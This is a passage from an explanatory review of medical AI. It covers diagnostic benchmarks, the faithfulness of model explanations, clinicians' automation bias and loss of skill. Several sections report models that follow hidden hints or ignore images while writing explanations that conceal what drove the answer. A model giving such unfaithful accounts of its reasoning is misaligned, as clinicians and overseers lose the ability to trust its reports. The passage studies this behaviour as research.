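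These are the developer's own tests, and another language model did the marking. The settings also put some rivals at a disadvantage. The developer ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), while allowing Harrison.Rad 300, in an exam that awards marks for describing the findings. Turning off reasoning may not have mattered much, since GPT-5's score on the first RadLE hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.4 could write longer answers than Harrison.Rad, so the length limit can't explain its low score. Harrison.Rad's specialised training is a more likely reason for most of the gap between those two models.

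Every X-ray in the short-case exam is abnormal, so the headline result doesn't test whether a model can recognise a normal film, which an emergency department needs it to do. In an older version of the exam, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025, about half the films in each paper were normal. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24% of 70 simulated papers in that format, and the version that consults other models passed 16%. The company attributes the lower figure to longer, more detailed answers, which lose marks on normal films. The pass mark was 90%, a hard standard, and again no rival passed any paper.

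In a 2025 challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, reviewers found draft reports from the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for reports written by radiologists. The gap is smaller than most results for general models would suggest, and the task is closer to a radiologist's daily work. Neither version is cleared for clinical use.

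### Asking questions before diagnosing

According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question the patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses before settling on one. Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026.

The main test of MAI-DxO used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into simulated consultations. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 22% for doctors working from memory and 36% for doctors with textbooks and internet search. On cases drawn from the records of an American emergency department, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The second result matters more for a patient with an ordinary complaint such as a cough, because those cases were common ones.

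The new study's comparison is fairer than Microsoft's first one. In 2025 the company reported 85% accuracy for MAI-DxO and 19.9% for 21 doctors, but as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, those doctors could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. Access to references narrowed the gap in the new study, but it remained large. The doctors were still generalists, whereas specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this difficult. This matters less for the emergency cases, which generalists see every day.

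Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best, and Microsoft's coordination of the agents added to it. The 83% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 30% on the first RadLE, where the model received one image and had to name a disease. MAI-DxO could ask about the history and order more tests. Its score measures that whole process, so the higher figure does not show that the agents made GPT-5 better at reading scans.

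The system did all this in simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test did not establish how the system would affect patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system on real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

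## Whether a written explanation shows how the answer was reached

A doctor who can't rely on a model's stated confidence might read its explanation instead. Suppose the 70-year-old man's X-ray shows an opacity at the base of the right lung, and the model answers "pneumonia" and gives a reason. The reason is correct if its claims about the X-ray and the disease are true. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

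An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. In the first three rows below, the model based its answer on the wording of the question and would have written "pneumonia" for any X-ray.

| Reason the model gives | What produced the answer | Correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung" | The question | Yes | Yes | No |
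| "There is an opacity at the base of the left lung" | The question | No | Yes | No |
| "The ribs are intact" | The question | Yes | No | No |
| "The marker in the corner is a sign of pneumonia" | The marker | No | No | Yes |

The case in the first row is the hardest to catch. The doctor finds the opacity on the film and reasonably concludes that the model used it, but the model would give the same answer for a patient with clear lungs.

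Plausibility also depends on the reader. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ten lay people and five doctors to rate three chatbots' replies to patients' written questions. The doctors found clear differences in accuracy between the chatbots, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

### Why an explanation may be a rationalisation

A model writes its explanation word by word, just as it writes its answer. If it first answers "pneumonia", it continues with text that is likely to follow that answer, such as a description of an opacity. It could write the same description regardless of how it reached the answer.

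In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model still has the image and the question, and its answer can depend on them directly. A hint in the question can also bias the reasoning towards one answer from the first sentence.

Training does little to make a model's written explanation match how it reached its answer. Radiologists' reports describe patients' lungs, so a model trained to imitate them gets no examples of a network accurately explaining its own calculations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives the same reward whether the explanation is accurate or invented.

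In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial models 60 Italian medical exam questions, first with the right images and then with blank ones. Some answers stayed the same while the descriptions supporting them contradicted each other. The researchers suggest that the models chose an answer first and then justified it, which fits this pattern, but they don't report how often the pattern occurred.

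### What doctors found when they checked

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of whether a model's explanations are correct. It tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step. Nine doctors, each in their own specialty, graded these three parts against the journal's explanations.

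GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The doctors scored 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% with reference materials. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed explanation. Of the correct answers, 27.2% had flaws in the image description, 12.4% in the reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge, and some had more than one type. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

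The 35.5% figure depends partly on who was grading, since only one doctor graded each answer. When Jin and colleagues had a second doctor grade the 34 internal medicine cases, the two doctors' agreement about the image descriptions was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors who answered more of the quizzes correctly also tended to find more flaws. Doctors who scored lower may have missed some, so the true rate may be higher.

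GPT-4V is obsolete, but newer models still often misread images. *ClinHallu* (2026) separates visual errors from errors of medical knowledge in these models' reasoning. On VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, the average rate was 42.9% for visual errors and 13.7% for knowledge errors. Correcting the visual part of the reasoning raised accuracy by 15.5 points, while correcting the knowledge part raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, knowledge was the main obstacle.

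More reasoning doesn't reliably correct a model's misreading of an image. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models often score lower on medical image questions when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. The researchers suspect that the later steps build on an early misreading. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about rare anatomy, such as two kidneys fused into one. Varying the amount of reasoning changed each model's accuracy by only one to four points.

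### Errors in GPT-5's reasoning

Datta and colleagues, who created Radiology's Last Exam, also classified the errors in the models' reasoning on its cases. They distinguish errors of perception, interpretation and communication, and illustrate each type with examples from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: missed finding | A ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder | No mention of the ballooning |
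| Perception: invented finding | Normal kidneys, in the same image | Many cysts in both kidneys, leading to a diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease |
| Perception: wrong location | A parasitic cyst in the right atrium of the heart | A cyst in the central chest, not placed in the atrium |
| Interpretation: wrong cause | A dislocated joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, correctly described, but a diagnosis of a dislocated shoulder |
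| Interpretation: stopping too early | Joubert syndrome, a rare malformation of the brain | A different brain disease, based on one affected area, with "no further explanations needed" |
| Communication: findings contradict the conclusion | An abnormal chest X-ray | Signs of over-inflated lungs, then the conclusion that the film was normal |

The taxonomy also covers biases that may contribute to these errors. GPT-5 tended to diagnose rare conditions of the lung's blood vessels as pneumonia or pulmonary embolism, perhaps because its training data contained many more examples of the latter two. On a scan of a foot with two abnormal connections between bones, it described both but named only one in its diagnosis. The prompt required a single diagnosis, which probably contributed to the omission as much as the model's reasoning did.

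Datta and colleagues give examples but no counts, so the taxonomy doesn't show which errors are most common. It also classifies only what the model wrote, so it can't show whether GPT-5 failed to detect the ureterocele or encoded the ballooning but left it out of the text. The team warns that these patterns are tendencies, not established mechanisms.

The contradictory chest X-ray is the only case in the table where the text alone gives a reader reason to suspect that the explanation is unfaithful. Over-inflated lungs are not a reason to call a film normal, so something other than the written findings probably determined the answer. When the findings and the answer agree, a reader needs an experiment to tell whether the findings produced the answer.

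### Testing with misleading hints

One way to test an explanation is to add a misleading hint to the prompt and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer changes to match the hint and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out what caused the change.

Afolabi and colleagues added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 text-only medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half. A subtler cue, making option B the correct answer to every worked example, had almost no effect, and the models rarely chose B wrongly on the next question.

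The team also tested whether the model's answers depended on the evidence in its explanations. Each reasoning step had to quote a passage from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of rationalisation. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If fever, cough and crackling lungs all point to pneumonia, a faithful explanation may cite all three, and deleting any one would not change the answer. The hints are stronger evidence because the researchers know what caused the answer to change.

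*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decisions, found that explanations of correct answers often scored lower on causal faithfulness than explanations of wrong ones. Redundant clues could help explain this result as well, since easy questions may contain more clues that point the same way. Whatever the cause, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its explanations are faithful.

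A model can mention a hint in its explanation and still be misled by it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this with non-medical images, including pictures of coloured shapes. They took 50 pictures on which the open model Qwen2.5-VL had named the right colour, then added marks suggesting a wrong one. The model gave the wrong colour for 44 pictures, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also suggested the wrong colour in the text, the errors rose to 49, but only six explanations mentioned neither hint.

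Even then, 41 of the 49 explanations did not mention the marks on the picture, because most that mentioned a hint mentioned only the text. A medical model might likewise acknowledge the report pasted into its prompt but not the arrow someone had drawn on the film. For 40 of the pictures, the researchers told the model to describe its evidence and mention any hints. It then acknowledged a hint with every wrong answer, but still got 39 of the 40 wrong.

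### Testing with swapped images and edited reasoning

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) applied the image swap test to explanations. They gave 400 medical questions to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, two of which had extra medical training, and replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark. With the original images, 68% to 74% of responses described something visible that the question hadn't mentioned. In 53% to 61% of those responses, the answer stayed the same after the swap.

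One question was whether the liver on an abdominal CT scan was normal. After the researchers replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, a version trained further on text alone wrote that such an X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal. The version trained further with images did not give a definite answer.

The correct answer may be the same after a random replacement, so the 53% to 61% range probably overstates how often the models ignored what they described. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* avoids this problem by using opposite-label swaps, but that study tested answers, not explanations.

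There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as whether a finding was present or which side it was on, then had the model complete its answer from the edited text. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so the models were responding to the content.

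The result depends heavily on the method. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. Both models were also much less likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, even when the text appeared as their own reasoning. LLaVA-Med followed 17% of these edits and MedGemma 47%. An explanation may therefore name one side while the answer implies the other, an error that could lead to surgery on the wrong side.

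LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and most of the edits to it reversed whether something was present, which nearly dictates a yes-or-no answer. More importantly, the experiment tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether the image affects the reasoning. LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question in the chest X-ray swap test. A model's answers can closely follow its reasoning even if the image had no influence on that reasoning.

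### Coloured maps as explanations

Some systems explain an answer with a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that supposedly influenced it most. Many of these maps display attention, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether the highlighted regions influenced the answer. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 squares, hid one square at a time and measured how much MedGemma's preference for its answer shifted.

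The squares of the X-ray that received the most attention tended to affect the answer slightly less than the others. The correlation was −0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and it was 0.06 on a second set of X-rays. Hiding one small square may understate the importance of a finding that covers several, but a doctor still could not use these attention maps to tell which part of the X-ray had produced the answer.

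The result also weakens some evidence of rationalisation. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes non-medical cases in which a model's attention fell on the right part of a picture but its text described that part wrongly. The paper interprets this as the model overriding what it had seen. But if attention is a poor guide to what a model uses, the model may instead have misread the picture.

### When an unfaithful explanation still helps

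One view is that an explanation is useful because it directs a clinician to something they can verify, and that whether it shows how the model reached its answer matters much less. If the explanation for a "pneumonia" answer mentions an opacity at the base of the right lung, a doctor can look for it in the image. If the opacity is there, it is evidence regardless of how the model produced the answer.

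*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained to write out its reasoning in steps tied to visible findings. In a test with expert radiologists, the full reasoning helped them check for errors and finish reports faster. It also made them more confident, which helps only when the answer is right.

The argument depends on who checks the explanation. A patient usually can't tell whether an opacity is there, and a second AI model may be misled by a fluent explanation. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect false statements about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of them when it saw only the statement and the image, 70% when it also saw a rationale written by a clinician, and 96% when the rationale was written by a language model. In all three conditions, about half of the statements it flagged were true.

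Whether an explanation faithfully shows how a model reached its answer matters more to a hospital deciding whether to use the model on thousands of patients than to a doctor diagnosing one. Confirming that an opacity is present supports one patient's pneumonia diagnosis, but the hospital needs to know whether the model will stop answering "pneumonia" when there is no opacity.

Checking an explanation also can't reveal what it leaves out. A doctor who checked GPT-5's account of the ureterocele case would find no cysts in the kidneys and reject the diagnosis of polycystic disease, but nothing in the explanation would direct the doctor to the ballooning at the bladder.

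## How wrong AI advice changes clinicians' decisions

Suppose the 70-year-old man has heart failure, but the model outputs "pneumonia" and the doctor prescribes antibiotics because of it. Researchers call this an error of commission, meaning that the doctor acted on wrong advice. If his X-ray also shows a small nodule, and the doctor misses it because the model didn't flag it, that second mistake is called an error of omission.

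Automation bias, or checking less carefully after seeing an automated answer, can lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. But a clinician who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so measuring the effect of the advice requires a comparison with what clinicians decide without it. To show that automation matters, an experiment also has to test the same advice from a human source. Most experiments so far lack at least one of these comparisons.

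### Wrong suggestions on real images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A BI-RADS rating is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* points out, but it helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

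| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestion was correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that looked only at cases the software got right could not tell which of its radiologists would catch a mistake. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. In a clinic, ratings that are too high can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

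The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no comparison without AI. The results therefore don't show how many of the wrong ratings the radiologists would have given anyway. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan, first alone and then in three later sessions with results supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had made up these results, and 12 were wrong. Four of the wrong results labeled X-rays showing lung cancer as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when working alone and between 21% and 33% with the supposed AI, depending on how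 the results were presented. The other eight wrong results labeled X-rays without cancer as abnormal. The radiologists requested unnecessary scans for these X-rays 51% of the time when working alone and 81% to 86% of the time with the supposed AI.

The same radiologists therefore made more errors of both kinds. The size of the increase is uncertain because the analysis covers only five readers, who together made only 20 decisions per session about the missed cancers. The eight films without cancer must also have been unusually difficult, since the radiologists were wrong about half of them without advice.

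Real software had a less uniform effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial detection program that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But on the 14 healthy cases where the program raised a false alarm, their specificity improved from 21% to 39%.

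One possible reason is that each prompt came with a score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area when reading alone. The program marked three areas but gave them scores of only 10% to 35%, and with its help only two readers marked anything. The low scores may have reassured them. Alternatively, the readers may have been more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Because the unaided round always came first, the study can't separate these explanations.

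Eye tracking hints at how the omissions arise. When the program had missed a cancer, the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. Searching this way saves effort when the software has marked the cancer but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

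### Written cases and experience

Experience protected doctors from wrong AI advice much better in a study without images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 fictional breast patients. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which fitted the case in one version and contradicted it in the other.

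Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI estimate fitted the case and 45% when it didn't. On malignant cases, their right decisions fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. Advanced residents hardly changed, at 91% and 89%. They also noticed the problem, since their median confidence in the estimate dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

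The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had practised far longer than these advanced residents, but wrong suggestions still misled them. The difference may be due to the task. The residents received the findings in words, so they only had to recognise that a low risk estimate contradicted a description of a suspicious mass. The wrong estimates were also far off, typically by about 40 percentage points. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find and judge the mass first, and the suggestion can affect that step too. The residents' results are therefore weak evidence of whether senior doctors can resist wrong advice about an image they have to interpret themselves.

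### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians even after training in the use of AI. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

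Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis in the answers was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

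Only half the cases included a wrong recommendation, so the average understates its effect. If the errors affected only those cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. Consulting GPT-4o was also optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians in each group did so.

The trial doesn't show that the course was useless. Every participant had taken it, so untrained physicians might have lost even more.

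Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might do just as badly.

Testing for automation bias in the strict sense requires a control group that receives the same planted errors attributed to a human colleague, and another group that receives the correct recommendations attributed to that colleague. The bias is the loss of accuracy caused by wrong advice labelled "AI" minus the loss caused by the same advice labelled "colleague". If both losses are 14 points, the AI label has no additional effect.

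An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), used almost the same design. It showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history and written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts prepared all the advice, but it was labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

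The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice still misled many of them. Individuals also varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and about the same share diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly.

This result supports the three critics, although it comes from 2021, before doctors had any experience of fluent chatbots. It matters less to the patient, who receives the wrong treatment either way, than to the choice of remedy. If advice in general misleads doctors, warning them about AI will achieve little, and the timing of the advice may be more important. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software may show its answer first.

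### How often doctors would have agreed anyway

The control group needed to answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection would still not show how doctors perform without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared doctors with and without AI advice in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations.

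When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the matches would therefore have occurred without the assistant's influence, presumably because the same misleading symptoms led both to the same error. The 17-point difference could reflect over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

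Across all the consultations, the right diagnosis was among the doctors' three suggestions in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors working alone could not consult any references, so the comparison favours the assistant, and the paper lists the assistant's maker among the authors' affiliations.

### Notes from real consultations

The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a randomised trial with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took a history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone were 29% shorter.

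A classifier trained to distinguish the 111 specialists' notes from notes on the other patients did no better than chance. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also found no significant differences. These results suggest that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions, since doing so should have made their notes different.

That is good evidence that the chatbot didn't systematically change the specialists' notes, but weaker evidence about what the specialists did when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the reports explicitly contradicted the notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the part of the note. A specialist who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same thing as one who reaches it independently. If a few specialists had copied a few wrong diagnoses, a classifier that detects patterns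 across hundreds of notes would probably have missed it.

Four of these experiments used real images, and in none of them did a multimodal language model give the advice.

| Study | What the clinicians assessed | Source of the advice | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Real mammograms | Researchers, presented as AI | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Real chest X-rays | Researchers, presented as AI | Yes |
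| Taib and colleagues | Real mammograms | Commercial detection program | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | Real chest X-rays | Human experts, presented as AI or human | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Written imaging reports | ChatGPT-4 Turbo, checked by radiologists | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written cases | GPT-4o, with planted errors | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated consultations | Assistant based on GPT-4o | Yes |
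| Tao and colleagues | Real patients | Chatbot based on a small GPT-4 model | Yes |

So nobody in these studies was in the position of the emergency doctor who uploads the man's X-ray and reads "pneumonia". A detection program marks a place on the film that the doctor can inspect, whereas a language model names a disease and usually gives a reason for it. Sánchez suspects that fluent language makes over-reliance more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The next section covers experiments on explanations, which come closer to doing so.

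### How accurate advice has to be

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help on balance. Suppose clinicians score a₁ when the advice is right, a₀ when it is wrong, and u when they work unaided. If the advice is right with probability p, their average score with it is

p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀

This is higher than u only if

p > (u − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

For the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, a₁ is 0.823 and a₀ is 0.455. Nobody measured u, so it has to be assumed. If they would have rated 75% of the mammograms correctly alone, the threshold is

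(0.75 − 0.455) / (0.823 − 0.455) = 0.295 / 0.368 ≈ 0.80

The AI advice has to be right about 80% of the time before it helps the clinicians. In the experiment's main set, it was right 70% of the time, which would have lowered their average accuracy to about 71%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed score:

| Assumed unaided score | Accuracy the advice must exceed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 53% |
| 70% | 67% |
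| 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

These radiologists scored only 82.3% even when every suggestion was right, so even perfectly accurate advice would not help a reader who scores above that unaided. Less skilled readers can gain from less accurate advice because their unaided scores are lower. But they also tend to score lower when the advice is wrong (a lower a₀), which raises the accuracy the advice needs to help them.

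The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are as hard for an unaided clinician as the cases it gets right. Often they are harder. A more general version uses separate unaided scores, u₁ for cases where the advice is right and u₀ for cases where it is wrong:

change in score = p × (a₁ − u₁) − (1 − p) × (u₀ − a₀)

Taib and colleagues found that the software's failure to mark a cancer lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points. If its prompts raised sensitivity by 5 points on the cancers it did mark (an assumed figure), the software would have to mark more than 32/37 of all cancers, or about 86%, to raise sensitivity overall.

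Good software can pass such a test. In the Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists with AI support presumably followed some wrong prompts too, but the correct prompts helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

The threshold is also less precise than it looks, because the formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan. In addition, a₀ isn't fixed. Clinicians who use a program that is right 99% of the time have good reason to stop checking it, so they may catch fewer of its rare mistakes than people in an experiment where nearly a third of the suggestions are wrong.

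### Loss of skill

The unaided score may not be fixed either. If doctors grow used to relying on software, they may become worse at working without it.

The main evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still carried out some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarises their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

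The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. The share of women fell from 62% to 55% in the later group, but this can't explain the drop, because men were more likely to have adenomas. Other differences are harder to rule out. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't say whether the later patients who had unaided examinations were chosen at random. It also doesn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

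Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, which would probably be easier to reverse.

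It is also unclear whether patients were worse off after the change. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They found cancer in 1.2% of examinations, compared with 0.8% before the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed a similar program in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with the program and 2,356 without it, matched for patient characteristics. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the installation maintained their higher detection rate when working without the program, and those who had found few showed no significant change.

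Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more invasive cancers without the program than with it. They suggest that the program draws attention to tiny, harmless growths and away from dangerous ones, which would be an error of omission while using the program rather than a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without the program and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for a doctor to see without help. They attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, but the size of the cancers doesn't fully rule out distraction.

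If relying on AI does erode doctors' skill, studies will also overstate its benefit. Suppose the experienced radiologists' unaided score fell from 75% to 69% because of this reliance. The break-even accuracy would then fall from 80% to 64%, and the same advice would look more valuable only because the radiologists had become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials may have arisen this way, because doctors already used to the software examined patients less well without it. To check, researchers would need to know which doctors in each trial had used such software before.

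## How explanations change clinicians' reliance on AI advice

In most of the experiments with wrong AI advice, clinicians saw a rating, a mark or a short verdict. A language model's output also includes reasons. These could help the doctor treating the 70-year-old man notice that "pneumonia" is wrong, or make the doctor more willing to accept it.

Average accuracy can't distinguish these effects, because gains when the advice is right can hide losses when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation contains no useful information but makes clinicians follow the advice more often, so that their accuracy rises by 5 points when the advice is right and falls by 5 points when it is wrong. If the advice is right 70% of the time, average accuracy rises by 2 points, although nobody has become better at detecting errors. If the advice is right 27% of the time, average accuracy falls by 2.3 points. To show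 that explanations help clinicians catch errors, researchers have to report accuracy separately for cases where the advice is wrong.

### Pictures as explanations

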